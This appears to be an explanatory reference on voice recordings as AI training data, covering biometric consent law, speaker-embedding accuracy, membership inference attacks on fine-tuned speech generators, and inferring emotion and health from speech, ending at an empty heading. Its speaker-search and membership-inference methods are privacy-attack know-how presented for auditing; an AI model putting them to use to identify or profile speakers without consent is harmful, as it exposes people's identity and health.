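# Voice recordings as AI training data: biometric law, consent and documentation

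## How voice recordings become training data

A large speech model is a neural network that developers train on thousands to millions of hours of recorded speech to transcribe speech, generate it or hold a spoken conversation. These models run dictation software, automatic captions, audiobook narration and voice assistants. The recordings come from paid speakers, call centres, audiobooks and parliamentary debates, and in the largest collections from podcasts and online video. Because a voice can identify the speaker, privacy law applies to many of these recordings. The most important statutes are the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires notice and a signed release before a company collects a voiceprint, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

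Several of the steps that turn a voice recording into training data create new data about the speaker, which the speaker never provided. Anyone who assembles or checks a speech training set therefore needs to understand the whole process.

### One sentence, written and spoken

Suppose a caller leaves this message: "It's Maria Keller, and I need to move Thursday's appointment." A transcript contains her name and a small fact about her week. If the name is deleted, a stranger can no longer tell from the transcript who left the message.

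The same ten words take about four seconds to say aloud. A listener may gather from hearing them that the caller is a woman of about seventy who grew up far from where she now lives, that she is hoarse, that she hesitates before "Thursday" and that she is standing near a road, though some of these guesses may be wrong. Her sister would recognise her voice before she said her surname. In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025) call this "side information" bundled with the message. They include health, emotion, identity and background in it, and note that the room and the recording equipment can also help to identify a speaker. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a report on a research competition in disguising voices, adds personality, ethnic origin and socio-economic status.

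An editor can bleep out the two words of Maria Keller's name, but the other eight are still in her voice. Her voice runs through every syllable, so removing it means changing the whole recording. Engineers use the term speaker anonymisation for altering speech so that the words remain usable and the speaker is hard to recognise. According to the competition report, this is difficult because a system has to conceal the voice while keeping the words and, in the latest round, the emotion as well. Even if the voice is perfectly disguised, background sounds or the content itself can reveal who is speaking.

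Transcripts can also help identify speakers. Bäckström and colleagues found identifying information in people's linguistic style, though less than in the measurements that speaker-recognition software takes from the voice. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) tests ways of altering voices with a mathematical privacy guarantee, and reports that these methods don't prevent identification through linguistic style.

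### Recognising and copying a voice

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording so that embeddings of the same voice lie close together. To compare two embeddings, a and b, software usually takes their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that background noise, the recording channel and even the particular sounds spoken can also shift the score.

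Speaker verification compares two recordings to test whether they come from the same person, as when a bank checks that a caller is the customer she claims to be. Speaker identification compares a recording with a database of known voices to find out which of them is speaking, and normally picks the closest. In a large database, the closest voice may well belong to someone else. But Bäckström and colleagues point out that a true speaker who ranks third or tenth has still lost some privacy, because the search has narrowed the list of likely speakers.

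A voiceprint is a representation of a voice that can identify its speaker. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) how a voice assistant uses one. The assistant computes a voiceprint when a user enrols, then computes another from each later command and checks for a match. To identify the enrolled user, it may also have to process the voices of other people in the household who have not enrolled. BIPA covers voiceprints but does not define them, so whether every speaker embedding counts as one is a legal question, which a later section discusses.

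Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a model that needs only a few seconds of that person's speech. The person need not appear in the training data, because the model has learned from other people how voices vary. Leaving someone's recordings out of a training set therefore does not protect them from cloning.

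### Speech recognition

Speech recognition models learn to turn speech into text, mostly from short clips paired with transcripts. In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe preparing openly licensed recordings in 25 European languages. They converted every file to a single channel with 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and capped the final clips at 40 seconds. Voice activity detection software marked the stretches where someone was speaking.

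Human transcription costs too much at this scale, so OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper produced most of the transcripts, identifying the language in a first pass and transcribing the speech in a second. Whisper tends to invent text, particularly when the audio is noisy. Filters removed clips whose transcripts were repetitive, contained phrases Whisper often invents, such as "Thank you very much", or had an implausible number of characters for the clip's length. The filters kept about 61% of the hours of audio. The pipeline also processed the voices in the other 39%, although those recordings were left out of the finished dataset.

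Engineers next convert the sound into numbers that a network can use, called features. *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) describes a typical method, which takes a 25-millisecond window of audio every 10 milliseconds and computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. A second of speech becomes about 8,000 numbers. This conversion does not protect the speaker, because speaker-recognition networks commonly take the same kind of features as input.

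In training, the model receives the features and assigns probabilities to possible transcripts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the correct transcript more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. Many recent systems also include a language model. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts: an encoder that processes the sound, an adapter that converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model. The system described in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) follows this design. Its encoder is first trained on speech without transcripts, learning to predict stretches of audio that the developers have masked.

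According to the same report, some of Alibaba's models not only transcribe speech but also mark who spoke when, and one answers questions about a recording and can describe characteristics of the speaker. A consent form that mentions only transcription may not cover these uses, even if the developer assumes it does.

Diarisation divides a recording by speaker to mark who spoke when, with or without naming anyone. Alibaba's speaker labels apply only within one recording and do not indicate anyone's real-world identity. The usual method nonetheless uses the voice as an identifier. *SwanVoice* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software cuts the audio into chunks of speech, computes speaker embeddings and groups chunks with similar embeddings. A developer who has no interest in identifying anyone can therefore end up computing an embedding for every person in the collection.

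### Speech generation

A speech generator turns text into sound, and it has to learn the voice as part of that. The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) lists the steps for preparing recordings as converting them to one file format, detecting speech, removing noise, separating speakers (diarisation), transcribing by machine to filter out bad clips, and finally extracting speaker embeddings and speech tokens. In the JD.com pipeline, several recognisers transcribe each clip and the software keeps the most consistent version. It then stores the transcript, a speaker embedding, a compressed form of the sound and some metadata together as one training record. JD.com's developers keep an embedding for every clip because the model trains on them, whereas the developer of a recogniser can discard them after diarisation.

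During that training the model receives the text, the sound so far and an embedding computed from up to ten seconds of the clip, and it learns to produce the next 80 milliseconds. A later stage explicitly trains it to resemble a particular person's voice as well as to get the words right. A recogniser scores the words, and resemblance is scored by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated voice and a real reference voice. For the first few hundred steps the developers weight accuracy over resemblance by five to one, and then they reverse the ratio. Yang and colleagues observe that the field's standard evaluations rarely require developers to disclose whether the speakers consented.

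Other generators use audio tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a short stretch of sound, so that a language model can predict speech the way it predicts text. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that how much of the speaker the tokens keep depends on their design. "Semantic units" preserve what someone said, but speech rebuilt from them loses the speaker's identity and intonation. Neural codecs, designed to compress sound faithfully, keep the voice. Newer tokenisers, such as Mimi, combine the two aims. Mimi produces eight tokens 12.5 times a second, or 1,000 tokens for ten seconds of speech. The first token in each set of eight carries mainly content, and the other seven carry acoustic detail.

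So a company that deletes its audio files but keeps the tokens may still hold the speakers' voices. This may be true even of semantic units, since output that sounds anonymous does not prove that the tokens contain no trace of the speaker.

### Spoken conversation

Older voice assistants chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech generator, each waiting for the one before. This loses the quick replies, interruptions and murmured "mm-hm" of human conversation. Newer "full-duplex" models can listen and speak at once. Training them to do so requires conversations with each speaker on a separate track, because a single mixed track obscures who overlapped with whom. Lu and colleagues estimate that collecting such recordings costs roughly ten times as much per hour as collecting ordinary speech data. The work requires two people, two-channel equipment, precise time stamps, annotation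 and privacy compliance.

One way to avoid the cost is to separate the voices in mixed recordings. In *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) started with a public index of podcasts. They selected feeds by language, discarded music shows and episodes longer than three hours, and downloaded the rest. Diarisation software found the passages with exactly two speakers. The team dropped passages shorter than ten seconds and those in which one person did more than 80% of the talking. A separation model then estimated each voice and wrote one to the left channel and the other to the right. The clips average a little over a minute.

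This last step takes a recording in which a podcast guest's voice was mixed with the host's and produces a cleaned-up track of her alone, which is much the sort of material that voice cloning requires. *ConversationalVoice* (2026), which describes a similar pipeline, also selects a clean reference excerpt for each of the two speakers. Nakata and colleagues publish links, clip durations and code instead of the audio, mainly for copyright reasons. They let individuals ask for removal, but a guest can only ask if she knows that the corpus exists.

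Developers also make artificial conversations by having a language model write a script and a speech generator voice both parts. This eases the shortage, but developers still depend on real speakers. Lu and colleagues report that no current method can produce long stretches of two people talking at once, and the speech generator was itself trained on recordings of real people.

### The elements of consent

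Valid consent is informed, given freely for a specific purpose, and can be withdrawn. Later sections cover the requirements that Illinois and European law each add. The EDPB guidance is about voice assistants, but its examples also apply well to training data.

For consent to be informed, the speaker must know who will hold the recording and what they will do with it, including computing a voiceprint. The EDPB recommends that companies explain where they generate, store and match voiceprints, and who has access to them. The speaker must also have actually agreed. Someone who wakes a voice assistant by accident has very probably not consented to the recording that follows.

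Consent to a specific purpose does not cover other uses the company thinks of later. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's customers manage their accounts through a voice assistant. If the assistant's maker wants to reuse those recordings to improve its own speech recognition, that is separate processing for the maker's own purposes, and the maker is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a speaker's consent to help train a transcription model does not extend to training a voice-cloning model.

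The choice is free only if the speaker can refuse without undue disadvantage. A company that identifies users by voice should therefore offer another way to log in. Payment alone does not make the choice unfree. A stranger who answers an advertisement can still decline to be recorded, which is harder for an employee whose manager wants to record her calls.

Training data causes the most trouble when a user withdraws consent. The EDPB expects a provider to delete both the recording and its transcript when a user asks, and notes that some providers claimed they could not delete everything. It also accepts that deletion does not reverse actions already taken, so a song that the user added by voice stays on the playlist. A trained model is a much harder case, because the recording and millions of others together shaped its weights. Unlearning is an attempt to deal with this by changing the model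 so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used.

### Two invented corpora

Two examples serve for the rest of this reference. Both are invented, and the figures are round on purpose.

| | Small corpus (invented) | Large corpus (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Paid speakers | Speech gathered online |
| Hours | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Speakers | 4,000 | 500,000 |
| Average per speaker | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
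| Number of clips, at ten seconds each | 720,000 | 180 million |

We assume that 10,000 of the 500,000 speakers in the large corpus made their recordings in Illinois. Someone with a real collection like this would probably have to estimate that number, since online audio seldom comes with a reliable record of where the speaker was.

The builder of the small corpus pays every speaker, so can also give each one a consent form. The builder of the large corpus works from files and links. Some of the voices belong to the people who uploaded the files, and others to unnamed guests, callers and passers-by. If an average speaker withdraws from the small corpus, the builder has to find about 180 clips and can use payment records to trace them. In the large corpus, the builder has to find about 360 clips among 180 million. If no name is attached to the clips, the practical way to find them would be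 to compute an embedding of the speaker's voice and search the corpus for matches.

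## Measuring whether recordings and models identify the speaker

Searching 180 million clips for one speaker only works if embeddings can tell her voice from everyone else's. Most published accuracy figures, though impressive, come from comparing two recordings at a time, which is much easier than searching a whole corpus. Separate tests are needed to measure whether a trained model retains anyone's voice.

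### Training a speaker embedding

Developers train an embedding network to identify which of several thousand people is speaking in a clip, using many clips of each person. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) describes one of the most accurate recent systems. It starts from w2v-BERT 2.0, a network with about 600 million parameters that other researchers had already trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech in 143 languages. This network produces a list of numbers for every short slice of a clip. A pooling step condenses these lists into averages and measures of spread, giving more weight to the most informative moments. A final step reduces the result to the speaker embedding, which has 256 numbers regardless of the clip's length.

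During training, each person in the data also has a reference direction in the same 256-dimensional space. Let θ_j be the angle between a clip's embedding and person j's direction, and let y be the person who is really speaking. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

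The fraction works as the probability of the right speaker. The scale s, set to 32 here, sharpens the differences between angles. The margin m makes the task harder by treating the embedding as if it lay further from the right direction than it does. Li and colleagues set m at 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, and raise it to 0.5 in the final stage. To keep the loss low, the network has to place each person's clips close together and far from other people's clips. The team also adds noise and echo to many of the training clips so that the network learns to ignore them.

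After training, the developers throw away the reference directions and keep the network, which can compute an embedding for anyone, including people who were never in the training data.

### From similarity scores to error rates

Speaker verification software computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two recordings and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold t. A false match occurs when recordings of two different people score t or more, and a false rejection occurs when two recordings of the same person score less than t.

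false match rate = different-speaker pairs scoring t or more / all different-speaker pairs

false rejection rate = same-speaker pairs scoring below t / all same-speaker pairs

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 pairs of each kind (the numbers are invented). With t at 0.5, she counts 10 false matches and 60 false rejections. She lowers t to 0.4 and counts 30 of each. At 0.3 there are 90 false matches and 10 false rejections. The two rates are equal at 0.4, so the equal error rate (EER) is 3%.

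Guessing gives an EER of 50%. A bank wants the EER as low as possible, while someone trying to hide speakers' identities wants it close to 50%. The EER is a summary for comparing systems, and few operators would use the threshold that produces it. A bank would probably set t higher and tolerate more false rejections. The EER also depends heavily on which pairs the engineer chose.

### How accurate verification is now

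The usual benchmark is VoxCeleb1, a set of YouTube clips of celebrities. Li and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.12% on its original test list, or about one error in 800, and 0.55% on a harder list. The original list has 37,611 pairs of clips but only 40 speakers.

Shorter clips raise the error. In *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder*, Myoung, Han and colleagues (2025) kept one recording in each pair whole and shortened the other. Their best system had an EER of 0.77% on uncut recordings, 0.89% at three seconds, 1.21% at two seconds and 2.24% at one second. The ten-second clips in the two invented corpora are therefore long enough for accurate verification, at least when the sound is good.

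Noise offers little protection either. *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments* (2025) reports an EER of 3.31% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used embedding network, when the noise was as loud as the speech. Running noise-removal software first raised the EER to 7.68%. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) put the VoxCeleb1 recordings through 26 kinds of degradation, including filtering and telephone-line compression. The EER of their network, which they had trained on similar distortions, rose from 0.35% to 1.99% on four-second clips. *ReDimNet2* (2026) tests an earlier version of the same design outside its training domain and reports an EER of 3.13% on VOiCES, a set of recordings made with distant microphones in noisy rooms.

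Language matters more. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) describes a competition with training data in 40 languages and a final test in 38 others. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) reports on a strong entry whose EER was 2.18% on the development languages and 8.40% on the unseen ones. The first figure is slightly optimistic because Hosseini-Kivanani tuned the system on the same development recordings. On the unseen languages, the EER was about 7% when the two different people in a pair spoke different languages and almost 9% when they spoke the same one, so the system was evidently relying partly on language to tell speakers apart.

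Emotion can have an even larger effect. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared calm speech with fearful speech by the same actors, and the average EER across twelve networks rose from 8.3% to 25.6%. Five of the networks had no training in speaker recognition, so both figures are higher than a good system's would be. *OpenSVBench* (2026) reports an average EER across 18 public systems of 27.4% when the type of content changed between recordings, and 24.8% on tests of accent and dialect.

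A system can thus make one error in 800 on one test and one in four on another. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that this happens because a person's voice varies, unlike a fingerprint. An embedding is an estimate from a limited sample of someone's behaviour, and it also carries traces of the words, the microphone and the length of the clip. This is a good reason not to treat a match as proof of identity, but a much weaker reason to treat recordings as anonymous, since even an EER of 25% is far better than guessing.

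Training data also tends to make matching easier. The average speaker in the large corpus has an hour of speech, often from one podcast with one microphone. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* that, in recordings of Korean business meetings, embeddings were more alike when the clips came from the same or a similar session, because the recording channel affects them. It is therefore easier to link clips from one podcast episode than to link a podcast to a phone call. A builder can get a more realistic figure for her own corpus by testing pairs from different recordings and choosing different-speaker pairs of the same sex, language and accent.

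### Searching 500,000 voices

Now suppose one speaker asks to leave the large corpus, and the builder compares her voice with all 500,000 in it. The threshold gives a false match rate of 0.1%, which sounds strict. The expected number of false matches is the number of voices multiplied by the rate:

500,000 × 0.001 = 500

The list of matches will contain about 500 wrong people and, unless the system has rejected her, the right one. To expect only one false match, the builder would need a false match rate of 1 in 500,000, or 0.0002%, and a threshold that strict would reject many true matches. Searching clip by clip is no better, because at a rate of 0.1%, the builder would have to find the speaker's own 360 clips among about 180,000 false matches from 180 million clips.

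The real number would vary a lot between speakers. Borodin and colleagues describe a few "universal" embeddings that appear near the top of the search results for many voices. Their network has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.35% on pairs, but when they used it to search a large collection, on average only 74% of the top results came from the right speaker, or 77% after they re-sorted the results.

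*VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a system identifies speakers as the gallery, the set of known voices, grows. The system had to name the half of the test speakers who were in the gallery and reject the half who were not. The table gives the share of known speakers it named correctly when the gallery held one clip of each person.

| Voices in the gallery | Accepting 1% of strangers | Accepting 0.1% of strangers |
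|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | 88% |
| 600 | 83% | 69% |
| 6,000 | 66% | 21% |

The network in this test had an EER of 1.02% on VoxCeleb1, so the best current systems would do better. But *VoxWatch* (2023) shows the same trend. With the threshold set to miss 5% of the people on a watchlist, false alarms rose from 2.4% to 16.1% as the list grew from 50 voices to 500. Identification is also hard with small galleries when the speech is natural conversation. With only 53 people enrolled, the systems that Heo and colleagues tested on the Korean meetings correctly named the speaker in 82% to 88% of speech segments at a 1% false alarm rate.

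Someone whose voice is one of 500,000 in a corpus can still be at risk of being identified. The systems in the table had to reject speakers who weren't in the collection, which is the hard part. Someone who already knows that a person is in the collection can ignore the match threshold and take the closest voice. Lin and colleagues found that this identified the right person 88% of the time among 6,000 voices, and 97% of the time with five clips of each person. Even the list of 501 matches excludes 99.9% of the corpus, and a searcher who knows the person's language, sex and line of work could shorten it quickly. So voice search is too unreliable to be the builder's only way of honouring a withdrawal, but accurate enough to threaten the privacy of people in the corpus.

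### Three claims about what a model retains

People who say that a speech model "contains" someone's voice may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

| Claim | Must the person be in the training data? | Models for which researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can encode a new voice | No | Speaker-embedding networks and voice-cloning generators |
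| Its internal states reveal who is speaking now | No | Two live spoken-dialogue models and, on much thinner evidence, four sound-event networks |
| Its weights retain a particular training speaker | Yes | Generators with a fixed set of voices, and generators fine-tuned on a few dozen people |

Speaker verification is possible because models can encode voices they were not trained on. In the tests by Myoung and colleagues, for instance, no speaker appeared in both the training data and the test data. As with voice cloning, a model's ability to handle a new voice is no evidence that any particular person's recordings are in its weights.

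### What internal states reveal about the current speaker

In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues tested Moshi and SALM-Duplex, two systems that can listen and speak at the same time. They ran audiobook recordings through each model and saved its hidden states, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They then trained a speaker-recognition network on the hidden states from one group of readers and tested it on pairs of recordings from other readers.

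Moshi's EER was 6.4%, so its hidden states identify the speaker about as well as a mediocre voice-verification system would. The EER was 28.5% for SALM-Duplex, which the team rebuilt for the study. The difference seems to come from the encoder. SALM-Duplex uses an encoder originally trained for speech recognition, which rewards keeping the words and allows details of the voice to be lost. Moshi uses audio tokens designed to reconstruct the sound faithfully. When the team gave SALM-Duplex an encoder of that kind, its EER fell to 11.2%. In this version, the EER rose from 7.5% in the first layer to 20.1% in the last, whereas in Moshi the speaker was equally identifiable at every depth measured.

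This result also partly answers the earlier question about a company that deletes its audio and keeps the tokens. The models received information about the user's voice only through the tokens, so the tokens must have carried the speaker's identity. A company that logs hidden states, perhaps for debugging, may be storing that information too. The leakage grew over the first few turns of a conversation. The speech came from audiobook readings, so the figures might differ for natural conversation. Kuzmin and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the leakage, since a better attacker could extract more. Disguising the user's voice beforehand raised the EER to 35–41%. A later section covers such methods.

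Models that were not designed for speech can also capture who is speaking. Smart speakers and wearables use sound-event networks to detect alarms, coughs or breaking glass, and may send the networks' embeddings to a server instead of the audio. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) audited four of these networks with 100 two-second clips from five speakers in Mozilla's Common Voice collection. A simple classifier was given the embedding of one clip from each speaker and used to identify which of the five was speaking in other clips. Its accuracy was 0.72 with embeddings from CLAP, 0.52 with PANNs, 0.51 with AST and 0.43 with YAMNet, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

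The audit shows that these embeddings are not automatically anonymous, but with only five speakers it does not show how well they would identify one person among thousands. Chhaglani warns that the differences between the middle-ranking networks are small compared with the variation between runs. Common Voice contributors record themselves on their own equipment, so the classifier may have recognised some microphones as well as voices. The audit also reports that a classifier could infer gender, perfectly in CLAP's case, but the same five people could appear in both training and testing, so the classifier may have recognised the individuals rather than their gender.

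### Whether the weights retain a training speaker

Some models plainly identify the speakers they were trained on. Older speech generators typically offered a fixed set of voices, each belonging to someone in the training data, and could reproduce those voices without a sample. Newer generators copy the voice in a short reference clip, which makes it harder to tell whether the model itself identifies a speaker. When the output sounds like a training speaker, the resemblance may come entirely from the clip.

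A membership inference attack tries to determine whether particular data was in a model's training set. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for speech generators that a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset. The attacker gives the generator a clip of a person speaking and its transcript, then has it generate the same sentence. If the person was in the fine-tuning data, the copy should resemble the original more closely than it otherwise would. To test for a speaker, the attacker measures the cosine similarity between the two versions' speaker embeddings. To test for a specific recording, the attacker aligns the two versions in time and compares finer details such as pitch and pauses.

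The team fine-tuned three generators, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on roughly five hours of speech from fewer than 50 people. They measured the attack by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.84 and nearly 1.0 for speakers, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for individual recordings. The attack on recordings still worked when the non-members were other recordings of the same people, so the models had retained information about the particular recordings as well as the voices.

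CosyVoice2 has one part that predicts audio tokens and another that turns them into sound. Fine-tuning only the part that makes the sound exposed speakers almost as much as fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning only the token predictor exposed speakers much less but exposed individual recordings more. Freezing one part of a model therefore may not protect the people in the data.

This is good evidence that fine-tuned generators retain information about their training speakers. However, the team drew those speakers' test clips from the same pool as the training clips, so some had probably been in the training set. The attack might do worse with entirely new recordings of the same people. It also requires giving the generator a sample of the voice, so it does not show that the model would produce a training speaker's voice unprompted.

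Evidence from large models after general training suggests the opposite. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two open models that take in sound and produce text, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94 for Audio Flamingo 3 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. But a "blind baseline", a classifier that uses only simple features of the recordings and has no access to the model, scored almost 1.0. The training and test recordings sounded different, and the attack had probably detected that difference.

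On SPGISpeech, a collection of company earnings calls, the blind baseline could not distinguish the two halves, and the attack scored 0.52 and 0.51, close to guessing. Dong and colleagues argue that some memory of which voice goes with which words remains, because on another collection, VoxPopuli, a weak signal vanished when they replaced the speakers with a synthetic voice. This is weak support, because the blind baseline had also partly succeeded on VoxPopuli, and a synthetic voice removes the sound of the original room and microphone along with the speaker.

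These tests looked for single clips, so they might miss a trace that a person with 360 clips in the large corpus leaves across all of them. Because both models produce text, the results are weak evidence about speech generators. It is not yet known whether a generator retains particular people from hundreds of thousands of hours of general training, before any fine-tuning. The section on Illinois covers how the law treats weights that do retain a speaker.

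### A test for an auditor

Suppose a narrator suspects that a company fine-tuned its speech generator on her audiobooks. An auditor can investigate without seeing the weights or the training data, provided that the generator accepts a voice sample:

1. Collect seven to nine clips of the narrator, with transcripts. Collect the same from at least 99 comparison speakers who cannot have been in the training data, for example because they made their recordings after the model's release. Match them to her in sex, accent and recording quality.
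2. Give the generator each clip as the voice sample and its transcript as the text. Generate the sentence five times.
3. For each person, join the original clips and compute one speaker embedding. Do the same with the generated clips, and take the cosine similarity between the two.
4. Rank the scores. If the narrator was not in the training data and is otherwise like the comparison speakers, she has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first out of 100.
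5. If the original model is publicly available, repeat the test on it as it was before the company fine-tuned it. If she comes first there as well, her voice may just be easy to copy.

The generation and scoring follow Cai and colleagues, who found that accuracy levelled off at seven to nine clips. With that many clips, the attack on CosyVoice2 correctly identified about 95% of the training speakers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Dong and colleagues found that differences between recordings can be mistaken for memorization. The matched comparison speakers and the run on the original model guard against this.

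A positive result is strong evidence in a single case, but an auditor who screens many people will make some false accusations. If 1,000 people ask for the test and 100 of them were in the data, those rates would give about 95 correct findings and 9 wrong ones. A negative result is weaker evidence. XTTS-v2 was harder to test than the other two generators, and training with differential privacy, a method that mathematically limits the influence of any one example, made the attack on CosyVoice2 little better than guessing. A company could therefore have trained on the narrator's recordings with differential privacy and still passed the test.

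## Assessing what speech reveals about emotion and health

A recording can reveal a good deal about an unidentified speaker. Software can estimate sex, age and accent from a voice, and researchers have trained classifiers to detect emotions, Parkinson's disease, depression and dementia. Some of these methods work on almost any clear recording, but others work mainly on the dataset used to develop them.

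### Pitch, timing, voice quality and articulation

Most of these inferences rely on a few measurable features. Pitch is how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Timing covers speaking rate and the number and length of pauses, such as Maria Keller's hesitation before "Thursday". Voice quality depends on how regular the vibration is. Jitter measures how much the vibration cycles vary in length, shimmer measures how much they vary in strength, and both tend to rise when someone is hoarse. Formants reflect articulation. They are resonances a speaker shifts by moving the tongue, lips and jaw.

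Many conditions alter these features in similar ways. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) explain in *All I Hear is Noise* that Parkinson's disease makes muscles rigid, which can affect loudness, pitch, articulation and speaking rate. But ageing also tends to make speech slower, less precise and flatter in tone, according to *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer's detection*.

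A speaker's words can also be a sign of illness. In *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) associate dementia with more pronouns, more hesitation and a less varied vocabulary. Deleting the audio leaves most of these signs in the transcript.

### Classifiers and audio language models

To build a classifier, researchers collect recordings with labels such as "Parkinson's" and "healthy", then train software to find the combination of features that best separates the groups. Many recent systems take their features from a large speech network that others trained for general purposes. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus* (2026), Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues used nine such networks, trained almost entirely on healthy speech. They ran recordings through each network, averaged the numbers from one layer and trained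 a simple classifier on the averages.

Even a transcription model can be used to assess a speaker's health. In *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025) built a Parkinson's detector on Whisper. It did as well as or better than clinicians who had only the audio, especially with younger patients, women and mild cases.

Audio language models need no extra training, because a user can play a clip and ask about the speaker. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 22,064 real clips, mostly from public lectures. The open models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. The best score was 50% for age group and 54% for accent, and no model reached 50% on health. One model was right about income 61% of the time but about social class only 8%, so the income result needs repeating before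 anyone relies on it. Most open models rarely refused to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight but only 20% of those about health. Refusals offer little protection, since someone who has the recordings can choose a model that answers.

A model may recognise more about a speaker than its ordinary replies suggest. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models using mostly synthetic speech. The models could usually identify a cue such as a child's voice when asked about it directly, but often failed to act on it when answering an ordinary request. The paper also cites evidence that audio language models judge emotion largely from the words and do little better than guessing when only the tone conveys it.

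### Acted, perceived and felt emotion

An emotion label may record what a researcher asked an actor to perform, what listeners heard or what the speaker felt. Classifiers trained on one kind of label may predict another poorly.

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues studied 6,902 clips in which 431 Italian speakers acted six emotions or spoke neutrally. Five listeners judged each clip. A single listener named the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the five listeners' most common answer was correct 79% of the time. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the clips. The best classifier identified the intended emotion 82.5% of the time, averaged over the seven categories. It did better than a single listener, but it had trained on more than 4,000 clips from the same collection. What the speakers felt is unknown, so these percentages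 measure only how often listeners and the classifier recognized the intended emotion.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models can predict the emotion a speaker feels. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. They then tested the models on 273 spontaneous monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

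The audio model's agreement with listeners' ratings of activation was 0.48, but its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. For valence, the figures were 0.42 and 0.26. The listeners' activation ratings did not agree with the speakers' either, so the model was not missing something that people could hear.

The same model did much better on acted conversations, where its agreement with the speakers' self-ratings was 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. However, those speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they may have judged their performance much as an outsider would. A high score on acted speech is weak evidence that a system can detect what people feel.

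Valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, was easier to predict when people talked about something important to them. A language model given only the transcripts reached 0.8 on the monologues that mattered most to their speakers, although the same model had also been used to identify those monologues. A call centre that flags "angry" customers is therefore mostly acting on how they sound to others. A transcript of someone describing her divorce may reveal how she feels.

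### Parkinson's disease

Detecting Parkinson's from speech would be most useful in the early stages, since neurologists can usually recognise the disease later on. Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, found only two accessible datasets with enough medical detail to test this, with 100 and 108 speakers. The tests included just 30 early-stage patients. Averaged over three speaking tasks, the best area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83 on one dataset and 0.68 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

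Kopar and colleagues used Spanish, German and Czech collections of recordings from 100 to 176 people each. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the recording conditions changed, and by 16.3 points when they tested a classifier on a different collection in another language.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on another group of Germans, who were taking memory and language tests. Of 540 combinations of features, training data and speaking task, only nine separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately well, and none of the nine distinguished Parkinson's from dementia. This group included only 18 people with Parkinson's and 36 with dementia, so a larger study might find a difference. On present evidence, the classifiers detect that a speaker differs from healthy people, but not which disease is responsible.

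### Cognitive decline and depression

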